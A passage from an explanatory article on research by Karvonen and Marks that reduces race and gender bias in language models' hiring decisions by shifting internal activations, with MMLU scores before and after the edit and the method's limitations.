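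A simpler method sets the position to zero. In this example, zero does not lie between the two groups, so the model might receive numbers it rarely encounters. In early trials, the method worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral Small but badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, which sometimes stopped giving valid answers.

Moving activations to the midpoint reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to check whether the edit damaged the models' general abilities.

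| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss was tiny for two models but nearly 4 points for the smallest model. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points. These checks don't show whether the edited models still chose the best-qualified candidates.

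The edit also worked on real résumés, although the researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios. The same race direction reduced the gap between graduates of Black and White colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan whose method removed only about half the bias from two smaller models and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

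The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The method requires editing the model's activations, so a company that runs its own model could try it, but a customer who uses ChatGPT or Claude can't.

The method is most useful when race and gender should make no difference to the decision. It is less suited to correcting default assumptions, because a chatbot sometimes needs to distinguish men from women. An edit that hid the difference could leave it unable to tell which medallists competed in the men's Olympic rowing events and which in the women's.
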